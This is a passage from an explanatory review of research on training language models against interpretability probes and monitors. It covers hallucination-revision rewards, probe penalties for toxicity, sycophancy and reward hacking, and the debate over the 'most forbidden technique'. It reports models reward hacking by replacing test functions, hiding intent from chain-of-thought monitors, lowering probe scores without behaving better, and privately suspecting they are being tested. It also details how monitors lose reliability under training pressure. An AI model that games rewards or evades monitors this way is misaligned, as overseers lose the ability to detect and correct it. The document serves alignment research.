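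Most of the largest component therefore does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's article about the paper, makes the same point but gives a slightly lower figure of 24.9 points for the original model. It suggests that a revision prevents later claims from building on an error and may also make the model more careful overall. Answers with revisions contained 59 claims on average instead of 64, so the model does not simply say less.

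With one revision per claim, training raised the total reduction in hallucinations from 6% to 31% when revisions were separate from the answer and from 31% to 57% when they were in it, a gain of about 25 percentage points in either case. Choosing among 32 revisions added little more than one point.

The trained model achieves only the 10% reduction when used without the probes. The reward covered the revisions and not the original answers, so learning to revise false claims seems to have made the model slightly less likely to write them.

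The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the two reward probes. When revisions were part of the answer, errors fell by 39%, but the model by itself made as many false claims as before. When revisions were separate from the answer, errors fell by about 10%, less than a third of the reduction after RLFR. This suggests that the reinforcement learning added something beyond the labels, though the fine-tuning result comes from a single evaluation seed.

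### What counts as an improvement

The model often resolves an error by retracting the claim, which warns the reader but doesn't supply the right fact. With the full system, the probes detected 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of those, or about one in eight of all false claims. It properly retracted another 36% of the detected claims and left the rest unresolved.

The trained model also almost never maintained true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of them, depending on the run. This is probably because the reward rules give no credit for maintaining a claim. The 58% figure already subtracts this damage, but a user who knows a claim is true may still find it odd when the model retracts it.

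In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken revision derailed the rest. For example, when asked about the American court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first made a good correction. It then wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case, and kept discussing the case while repeatedly retracting what it had just written.

The evaluation also relied on the same model as the training. Gemini supplied the probes' labels and graded the final answers, with the same instructions and tools. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn its mistake and the evaluation will count the result as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, which lowers this risk, but they do not say how often they disagreed with Gemini.

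### Cost and general ability

The researchers estimate that scoring the revisions with the probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps, about 90 times less than the $344,064 it would have cost with Gemini and web search. Goodfire gives a lower figure for the probes, about $2,500 for the whole run of 360 steps.

This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling data for the probes. At the paper's price of $35 per 1,000 searches, and assuming one search per request, checking the 5 million claims would cost about $35,000 and grading 660,000 revisions about $23,000. With those costs included, the first training run is roughly six times cheaper than using Gemini as the reward. Later runs could reuse the probes, so the saving would grow towards the published figure.

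General ability hardly changed. Scores on nine of ten standard tests moved by at most one percentage point, and the score on the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The mathematics results are weak evidence because the test setup seems to have underestimated Gemma's ability. The original model scored 23.3% on the MATH test, while Google reports 83.8%.

Without revisions, the trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not avoid errors by making fewer claims. Gemini was told to consider accuracy, but it preferred the trained model's answer in only 50.9% of comparisons. A 10% drop in false claims is apparently too small to make an answer noticeably better overall.

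### Whether the probes still worked

Training against a probe can destroy its value as a monitor, so the researchers tested the probes on the trained model's own activations. When revisions were separate, the localisation and classification probes together caught 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% in the original model. About 88% of the claims they flagged were false. Training had used these two probes to find claims but never to reward the model for avoiding detection.

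Training was more likely to make the reward probes unreliable, because the model had learned to write revisions that they scored highly. The researchers used these probes to select the best of 32 revisions, once with the trained model's activations and once with the frozen copy's. Either way, the selected revisions resolved about 55% of the caught errors. Developers can therefore run the finished system with one model in memory instead of two.

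But this is a weak test of the reward probes, because selection made only a three-point difference in the trained model with either set of activations. A single revision with no selection already resolved 52% of the caught errors. In the original Gemma, selecting the best of 32 had raised the share from 17% to 31%. The trained model may write good revisions more consistently, or the probes may be unable to detect its remaining mistakes. The second explanation would be an early sign of gaming, and the equal scores don't rule it out.

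Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't support so general a claim, because with the frozen copy, the model got no reward for changing its representations. The trained model's next-token probabilities also stayed close to the original's, so its activations probably changed little. The next section covers training in which the penalty depends more directly on a probe.

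Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, calls the evidence on training against probes mixed. He suggests that probes might survive training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies but not long runs of reinforcement learning. RLFR was tested for only 360 steps on one 12-billion-parameter model, which is too little to settle the question. Longer runs on larger models, with a grader other than Gemini, would be a much stronger test.

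## Probe penalties against toxicity, sycophancy and reward hacking

RLFR used probe scores to reward good revisions. Probe scores can also penalize toxic language, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or cheating on a test. A model trained against a probe can learn to lower its score without behaving better, so researchers also check what probes can still detect after training.

### Two ways to penalise toxic language

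In the toxicity study mentioned in the first section, Wehner and Fritz tried two methods. Their linear probes gave the probability p that a text was toxic.

One method was supervised fine-tuning on data that included toxic text, with the objective

L = L_task + λ·p

Here the gradient passes back through the probe to the activations. The two terms conflict because L_task rewards the model for predicting toxic text. The experiment therefore tests whether the penalty can limit the toxicity a model learns from its data.

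The other method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one of them labelled as preferred. Wehner and Fritz used probe scores to choose the labels, so no gradient passed through the probe. If y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one, the standard DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β·[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.5, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers it to 0.41.

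### What the probes could still detect

Supervised fine-tuning without a penalty raised the model's toxicity rate from 22% to 40%. The table shows the results with penalties, including a comparison that used a text-based toxicity classifier instead of a probe. The three middle columns are AUROC scores.

| Source of penalty | Toxicity rate | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
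|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 34.2 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.9 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 34.0 |

The probe penalty prevented only 5 of the 18 points of added toxicity. That figure is uncertain, because the measurements varied a lot during training and a stronger penalty did not reliably help. When the researchers averaged the scores of ten probes, raising the penalty's weight, λ, from 1 to 1,000 changed the toxicity rate from 36% to 38%. Perplexity stayed almost the same, so the penalty did not harm general text prediction, but perplexity is a poor measure of abilities such as reasoning.

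The probe used in training was somewhat worse at detecting toxicity than the same kind of probe was after training with the text classifier. Retraining the probe eliminated this difference.

More surprisingly, held-out probes stayed accurate after DPO when a probe had labelled the preference pairs, but lost much of their accuracy when a text classifier had labelled them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages a model to keep the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. That can't fully explain the difference, because a text classifier's labels also distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. Wehner and Fritz couldn't tell whether DPO had removed the tendency towards toxicity or only kept it out of the replies.

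### Whether a diverse set of probes helps

Training against several probes might be safer, since a model would have to satisfy all of them. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 examples. The probes' directions differed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25.

Using ten probes reduced toxicity no more than using one, and held-out probes were no more accurate afterwards. Applying the ten one at a time on a fixed schedule gave an average toxicity rate of 35% across four values of λ, compared with 39% for averaging their scores or choosing one at random. But the schedule only matched the single probe.

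*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a similar result for harmfulness. A single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes gave similar trade-offs between safety and general ability. Updating the probes during training mattered far more than their number or type.

Probes with different directions may still share weaknesses, because they learn the same property from the same kind of data. Held-out probes can therefore lose accuracy along with the probe used in training, which makes them a less independent check than the low similarity between the probes' directions suggests.

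### Why a fresh probe does not vindicate the old one

A retrained probe with an AUROC of 0.97 shows that the model's activations still contain the information needed to detect toxicity. The old probe uses a fixed direction and usually a fixed threshold, so developers have to test it separately.

AUROC measures only whether toxic texts tend to score higher than harmless ones, regardless of the threshold, so even a good AUROC for the old probe is not enough. The scores below are invented.

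| | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | Toxic texts flagged at 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

The old probe still ranks the texts perfectly but no longer flags any of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would fix this. Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their supervised experiments, with all scores falling but staying in mostly the same order. But a developer needs newly labelled examples to discover the problem and choose the new threshold.

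In other cases, a new threshold may not be enough. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained language models to avoid reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the intended task. When gradients passed through the probe's score, hacking fell but the probe became much less accurate. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect hacking. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through it.

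Fel and colleagues distinguish between a concept that one probe can no longer detect and a concept that is gone from a layer. If a retrained linear probe detects the concept, the layer still contains it, but a failure to detect it doesn't prove that it is gone, because a more powerful probe might still find it.

Updating a probe throughout training may not be the best way to preserve monitoring. In the harmfulness setting from *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, Fel and colleagues found that rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the model reduced harmfulness more than rewards from updated probes did at the same level of general ability. The frozen-copy rewards also left the trained model easier to monitor.

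### From selecting replies to training against sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a probe inside a reward model, a separate model that scores replies and has learned from people's preferences. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so a reward model may favour sycophancy. The researchers trained the probe on about 400 examples, and it identified sycophancy in test examples with 94% accuracy. They then subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

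R̂ = R − λ·S

Suppose an honest reply has reward R = 4.5 and probe score S = −1, and a flattering one has R = 5 and S = 2. The flattering reply has the higher ordinary reward, but with λ = 0.5, the penalised reward R − λS is 5 for the honest reply and 4 for the flattering one.

The researchers used this reward to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from a language model, but did not train the model with it. To measure sycophancy, they asked for feedback on 300 poems and checked how much more positive the feedback was when the user claimed to like a poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more replies increased this gap with the ordinary reward but reduced it when the reward included the penalty.

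This was early evidence that a probe could correct a reward model's bias. The test was easy for the probe, however, because the reward model's activations for a given reply never changed. The probe's training data also included feedback on other poems, and the researchers did not measure whether the selected feedback was still useful. With another reward model, the ordinary reward alone reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further.

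Fel and colleagues later took the idea into DPO training. They penalise a model for relying on sycophancy when it favours one reply over another, rather than for representing it. Their loss is

L = L_task + λ·(average of ν²)

where ν measures how much the model's preference between two replies depends on the sycophancy direction in its activations. In a simple version, the preference is 2 × quality + 1 × agreement with the user, and the penalty pushes the second weight towards zero. The model can still represent whether a reply agrees with the user. In the first section's finance example, a label that probes could read but the output did not use was a failure. Here it is the goal.

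The probe penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data. It also preserved the models' general ability, but a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept.

### A coding task with a loophole

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes a probe penalty that seemed to prevent reward hacking completely. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems. A function, run_tests(), checked each solution, but the model could replace that function with its own version. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for proper formatting, and a wrong one earned only the 0.5. The model tried to exploit the loophole in the tests in 0.09% of answers before training, and it hacked in 79% after reinforcement learning without a safeguard.

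The researchers trained a linear probe on examples of hacking and subtracted 3 points whenever it flagged an answer. They did not pass gradients through the probe. For comparison, they simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by randomly reversing one in ten of the true labels.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Runs that learned to hack | Average hacking rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
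| Simulated monitor | 90% | 1 of 3 | 15% |

The probe did better despite being the less accurate monitor, and the researchers suggest that it may have detected early signs of hacking. But the accuracy figures are not really comparable. Each probe run produced about 51,000 answers, of which at most three were hacks, so the probe's 80% accuracy means that it wrongly flagged about one in five answers that weren't hacks. That figure is almost no evidence of how many hacks the probe would catch.

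The simulated monitor, by contrast, missed one hack in ten. If a monitor catches a share r of hacks and the penalty is P, the average reward for hacking is

3.5 − r·P

With r = 0.9 and P = 3, this is 0.8, still more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower this to −0.1 but would also penalize wrongly flagged answers more. With only three runs per monitor, the difference in the table could also be due to chance.

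A minority of runs with probes or other monitors showed possible signs of gaming. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training in the runs that learned to hack and changed little in the others. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence because so few runs learned to hack. A change in the mix of answers could also explain some of the drop. If a monitor is right about 95% of ordinary answers and 80% of hacks, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 80% if every answer became a hack, even if the monitor worked as before.

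### More runs and a less specialised probe

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is a larger study by the same researchers, with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. This time, most runs with a simple probe penalty learned to hack, and the models ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

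The main probe also differed in that it was trained to detect deception and sycophancy from examples unrelated to the coding task. On test data from the coding task, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of other answers. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks in the same environment, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

Wong and colleagues also trained a specialised probe on answers from three runs in which the model had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the model didn't learn to hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but its scores became unreliable, so an absence of hacking doesn't guarantee that the probe still works. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores for the same text were 0.32 lower on average with the trained model's activations than with the original model's.

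Blocking the gradient protected these probes less well than it did those in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The studies used different models, probes and penalties, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A score can also fall for more than one reason. For example, the deception probe's scores might fall if training made the model treat replacing the tests as normal.

An alternative, screening, leaves flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. Screening with probes prevented the fall in scores, but some runs still learned to hack. Because screening doesn't discourage hacking, the model can still learn it from hacks that aren't flagged. Even with true labels, four of ten runs learned to hack, partly because the labels did not count an answer as a hack if it replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

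The researchers then combined screening with a lower alarm threshold and easier training problems, and tested the combination on a medical chatbot that could earn half a point by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A simple probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy, but the combined method lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

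The probe was poor at recognising sycophancy. At the lower threshold, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers in test data but also 48% of the others, so the result is better evidence for the whole training recipe than for the probe. For biographies in which the model invented facts, the same approach reduced hacking by only 9 points. The probe used there caught 68% of such answers in test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

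## The dispute over using model internals to train for alignment

People can give a probe correct labels for toxic language or a replaced test function. Alignment (making an AI system do what its developers intend) also has to cover cases where people can't tell what has happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary vault.

### A vault that people watch through a camera

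An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes recent camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos would get good ratings. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict the fake picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its internal computation, even though the video doesn't show the tampering.

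An obvious remedy is to add a side head, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label only the situations they understand, so developers would train the reporter on those situations and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would fit the same labels. One, the direct translator, puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The other, the human simulator, infers what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

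| Situation | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors stop the thief | on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes it in full view | gone | no | no | no |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | gone | no | no | no |
| The thief feeds a perfect fake to the camera | gone | no | yes | none in training |

On the first three rows, both reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't determine which one training will produce. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. Suppose a fake fools the labellers in 1% of training cases, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The human simulator's average loss is 0.01, while the direct translator's is 0.056, because the loss penalises it for answering correctly when the labellers are wrong.

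If developers choose plans by asking a human simulator, which reports what people would believe rather than what is true, they select plans that fool people. A truthfulness probe trained on human labels could have the same flaw, and using it as a reward would build the flaw into the model.

Christiano and colleagues do not show that this usually happens. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gives some support for this. It describes language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still found the right answer. But errors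 made on cue are a much simpler problem than a fake that nobody can detect.

A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might get that reward by responding to an irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

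### The case against training on internals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the basic objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts, but also favours unaligned thoughts that the detector misses.

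The argument doesn't require a model to know about the detector or intend to deceive anyone. Training rewards a lower detector score, whether the model has dropped the unwanted behavior or only changed its representations so that the detector misses it. Developers may also fail to notice the problem, because the score they would use to find it has improved. A more capable model can find more ways to lower the score, so a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones.

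Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish how many unaligned thoughts training would remove and how many it would hide. A method that removed nearly all of them and hid very few would fit his description and still be useful. He also thinks that monitoring a model is not enough, because discovering that a system plans to kill people does not tell developers how to build an equally capable one that doesn't.

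Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train a model only on its output, not on their analysis of how it produced that output, because they use the analysis to find misbehaviour and training on it teaches the model to evade detection.

The rule drew on experiments with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in this text did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. Mowshowitz describes a typical sequence in which the model at first cheats and the monitor catches it. With a little training pressure, the model stops cheating, and with much more, it learns to cheat without alerting the monitor.

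Light pressure therefore helped, which seems to support moderation rather than a ban. Mowshowitz replies that "too much" turned out to be a remarkably small amount, and that developers have incentives to exceed it, because training on the monitor makes a model look better immediately while much of the long-term harm falls on other people. Even developers who never include the monitor's score in the reward apply some pressure when they fix the problems the monitor finds and leave the ones it misses.

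Training on chains of thought is an imperfect analogy for training on activations, however. Developers can fit new probes to other layers and other data after training, but if a model stops writing down its plans, a monitor that reads only the text cannot recover them. People can read written reasoning directly, whereas they already need a tool to read activations. A probe penalty can still change the written reasoning, so it may make both the text and the activations less useful for monitoring.

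### Four answers to the objection

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that ordinary training is unsafe because developers cannot see what a model is learning. Any dataset teaches a model many things at once, and developers discover the unwanted ones only by testing the finished model. The effects can be serious, as in emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in general.

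The company wants developers to see the separate lessons in each example and choose among them. Its illustration is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. For each SAE feature j, the researchers calculate

average over tokens of z_j·(d_j · g)

where z_j is the feature's activation, d_j its direction, and g the gradient of the loss at that token's activation. This is essentially the score CoCoMix uses to pick its concept labels. Here it estimates how strongly the example pushes on each feature, including those for arithmetic and pirate speech. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Eventually, a language model following written principles could make such choices for every example.

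Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the habit another way. Goodfire therefore follows a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". Preventative steering, which Goodfire names as an inspiration, fits this principle because it reduces the training pressure to learn the unwanted trait. Goodfire says its current techniques work on relatively simple behaviours and that all proposals for keeping monitoring reliable are still hypothetical. It also offers a training platform, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

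In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda defends the research but doesn't claim that developers should already use these methods on their most capable models. Nanda, who worked on CAFT and on the coding experiments in the previous section, points out that all training applies pressure to an imperfect measure of good behaviour. Whether that pressure does more harm when applied to internals than to outputs is an empirical question. Internals might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

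Nanda also questions how much useful interpretability-based oversight there is to protect. At the time of writing, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental.

One critic objects to Nanda's comparison with training on outputs because training on internals leaves developers nowhere further to look for hidden problems. After training on behaviour, they can still look in the chain of thought, and after that in the internals. The critic also predicts that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, and argues that the companies should have to prove that it doesn't. Nanda answers that internals offer many kinds of evidence, and that one kind may survive when another fails.

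Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, accepts that Yudkowsky's argument applies to language models but thinks another design might avoid the worst of the problem. People can feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to the content of beliefs. In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain updates beliefs to fit the evidence and separately uses rewards to update desires. The reward therefore doesn't directly train beliefs to look different to the system that reads them.

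A language model has no such separation, because the same parameters help represent the world and choose what to write. Byrnes later noted that even with the separation, a system might happen to form a deceptive plan that the detector misses. The reward would then make it repeat that plan.

### Whether honesty is easier to learn than evasion

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives this argument for expecting a model to learn honesty first. If a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacking, nearly all of the other 16 should be honest, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty.

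The argument is convincing for the start of training but not for a long run. Suppose that of 32 answers, 15 are honest, 16 are hacks that the probe flags, and one is a hack that it misses. If missed hacks and honest answers earn the same reward, training cuts hacking from 17 answers in 32 to about 1 in 16. But if missed hacks earn more, perhaps because the problems are too hard to solve honestly, their share will grow. If the ratio of missed hacks to honest answers doubled each round, it would go from 1:15 to 16:15 after four rounds, and most answers would be hacks again.

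How much reward an honest model can earn matters as much as the probe's initial accuracy. In RLFR, a model that doesn't know a fact can easily earn a reward by retracting its claim. In the coding experiments, the combination that worked best included easier problems.

Nanda makes a similar point about interventions in general. An intervention has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it, but if another good solution exists, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that deliberately works out how to defeat the probe.

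### How directly training reaches the activations

In a discussion below that essay, its author ranks four designs from least to most promising, based on how directly the training signal can change what the detector reads.

| Design | What the signal changes directly | How gaming could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes through the probe | The activations for a given text | A small shift moves them away from the probe's direction |
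| Probe score serves as a reward | The probability of each reply | The model learns replies that score well, or its activations drift |
| Probe reads a frozen copy | The probability of each reply | The model learns replies that mislead the frozen copy's probe |
| Beliefs and desires update separately | The value given to each plan | The model favours plans that the detector already misses |

The essay's explanation is that gradient descent can easily rotate one representation, while changing a complicated behaviour spread across the network takes much longer.

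One participant in the discussion of Nanda's post disputes the ranking. They expect a gradient through a probe to disable mainly that probe, but argue that with a reward, the model may learn ways of thinking that evade many probes. Most results in the previous section support blocking the gradient, but some probes became unreliable even when it was blocked.

Nanda is also wary of refitting a probe every hundred steps or so. Training against a frozen probe may leave information that a new probe can find, but repeated refitting may eventually teach the model representations that no simple probe can read. This did not happen in the toxicity and harmfulness experiments, where newly fitted probes still worked after training.

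### Whether two measurements fail together

A second measurement adds little protection if it tends to miss the same deceptive replies as the first. Suppose a probe and another check each miss 10% of deceptive replies. If their misses are independent, 1% get past both, compared with 10% if they miss exactly the same replies.

Two measurements may also work independently before training but both lose accuracy when developers optimise one of them. Checking how often they agree on the original model won't reveal whether this will happen. In the toxicity experiments, probes with different directions gave no extra protection.

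Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before release can be slow and use much more. For example, SAEs could serve in training, and language models that answer questions about activations could serve in testing. Goodfire admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the training and testing tools can be. It is more hopeful about activation-reading tools that rely less on that assumption.

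### Keeping a check out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, proposes a different limit from Mowshowitz. He would allow developers to train on internals as long as they reserve some measure for checking the result and don't train on that measure or anything remotely similar to it.

Mowshowitz's rule depends on where a training signal comes from, while Kokotajlo's depends on which independent checks remain, so the two can conflict. Penalizing a model based on an SAE feature breaks Mowshowitz's rule even if good independent checks remain. Rewarding outputs with a grader much like the one used in the final safety test satisfies Mowshowitz's rule but breaks Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's rule addresses the actual danger more directly, but it is harder to apply because developers have no agreed way to decide when two measurements are too similar.

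Defenders of conditional use have therefore proposed precautions for the training itself:

- Pass no gradient through the measurement, and preferably read it from a frozen copy.
- Choose tasks on which an honest model can earn a good reward.
- Penalise both detected misbehaviour and drift from the original model strongly enough. Convoluted replies written to get past a probe are usually improbable under the original model, so the second penalty discourages them.
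- Test the finished model with probes fitted to other data and layers, and with newly trained ones.

These precautions make gaming less likely, but only a check that survives training can show whether they worked.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes stricter limits. It argues that repeatedly alternating between training for capability and training against interpretability tools resembles natural selection, because each round removes the bad behaviours that the tools can detect and leaves the others to develop. It therefore recommends that a company train on such tools only once, run its safety evaluations on the version from before that training, and make that version as widely available as the new one. The tools can still read the old version, but evaluating it cannot reveal a problem that the last round of training introduced.

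A held-out check also loses value with use, even if its score never enters a reward. One reply to *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* imagines a company that keeps training new models until one passes. Each attempt produces an aligned model with probability p_a, a misaligned model that the check catches with probability p_c, or a misaligned model that it misses with probability p_u. The probability that the model finally released is misaligned is

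p_u / (1 − p_c)

With p_a = 0.5, p_c = 0.4 and p_u = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. The check reduces the risk from 50% to that level, but further attempts can't lower it any more. Training on internals would do better here only if it left less than a 17% chance of undetected misalignment. The formula treats each attempt as an independent draw, but a real developer would learn from the failures, which could lower the risk or merely select for problems that the check misses.

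Another reply is to monitor a measure of reward hacking during training without rewarding the model for a low value. If the measure rises, developers stop training, find and fix the tasks the model is exploiting, and restart from an earlier version of the model. This removes a cause of the misbehaviour and gives the model no direct incentive to hide it, though an undetected hack can still survive by chance.

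Developers may be tempted to train on any measurement they own. An outside assessor could keep a check private so that the developer can't train on it. OpenAI says it uses third-party assessors partly to guard against self-confirmation.

### A reader that stays outside training

The question has become more urgent because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, argues that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee it. The institute has also reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. In its view, other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. As written reasoning reveals less, developers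 have more reason to use activations in training, but losing the ability to read activations would also be a greater loss.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) show what a held-out reader might look like. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises

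‖h − ĥ‖²

so a text is good if it contains what the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the model under study stays frozen, so it cannot learn to evade the reader.

The method doesn't need human labels for what activations mean, which removes one source of pressure towards a human simulator. But the loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text, so the verbaliser may sometimes describe what a reader would infer from the text instead of what the activation contains.

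The reconstruction score was one minus the ratio of the error to the activations' total variance. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the networks were probably not communicating through a hidden code.

An intervention gives better evidence that the explanations describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a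 random vector.

NLAs can also detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Their explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked the measure by making the tests more realistic. It fell, as a valid measure should.

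In another experiment, automated auditors investigated a Claude Haiku 3.5 model trained to have a hidden motivation. None had access to the training data. Auditors with NLAs identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors without NLAs did so in less than 3%. The relative improvement is large, but a safety check that fails at least 85% of the time cannot show that a model is safe. NLA explanations also often include false details about the input, and Anthropic warns that their claims about a model's reasoning may be wrong in the same way. Its researchers look for recurring themes in the explanations and confirm them with other methods.

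An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so it currently takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training. It suits the compute-heavy half of Goodfire's split, but Anthropic is working to reduce the compute it needs. Pan and colleagues have already used LatentQA, a related reader, as a training loss, so the compute requirement alone won't keep NLAs out of training.

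An NLA can also influence training without supplying a reward. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model was treating the users as native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to find training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. Removing such examples would apply a little of the indirect pressure that Mowshowitz warns about, though it would also remove a cause of the error.

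NLA explanations mostly agreed with SAE features from the same activations. This supports the explanations' accuracy, but it also means that an NLA may not be an independent check on a model trained with SAEs. Nanda lists as unresolved the closely related question of whether training against a probe would also break other language-model readers.
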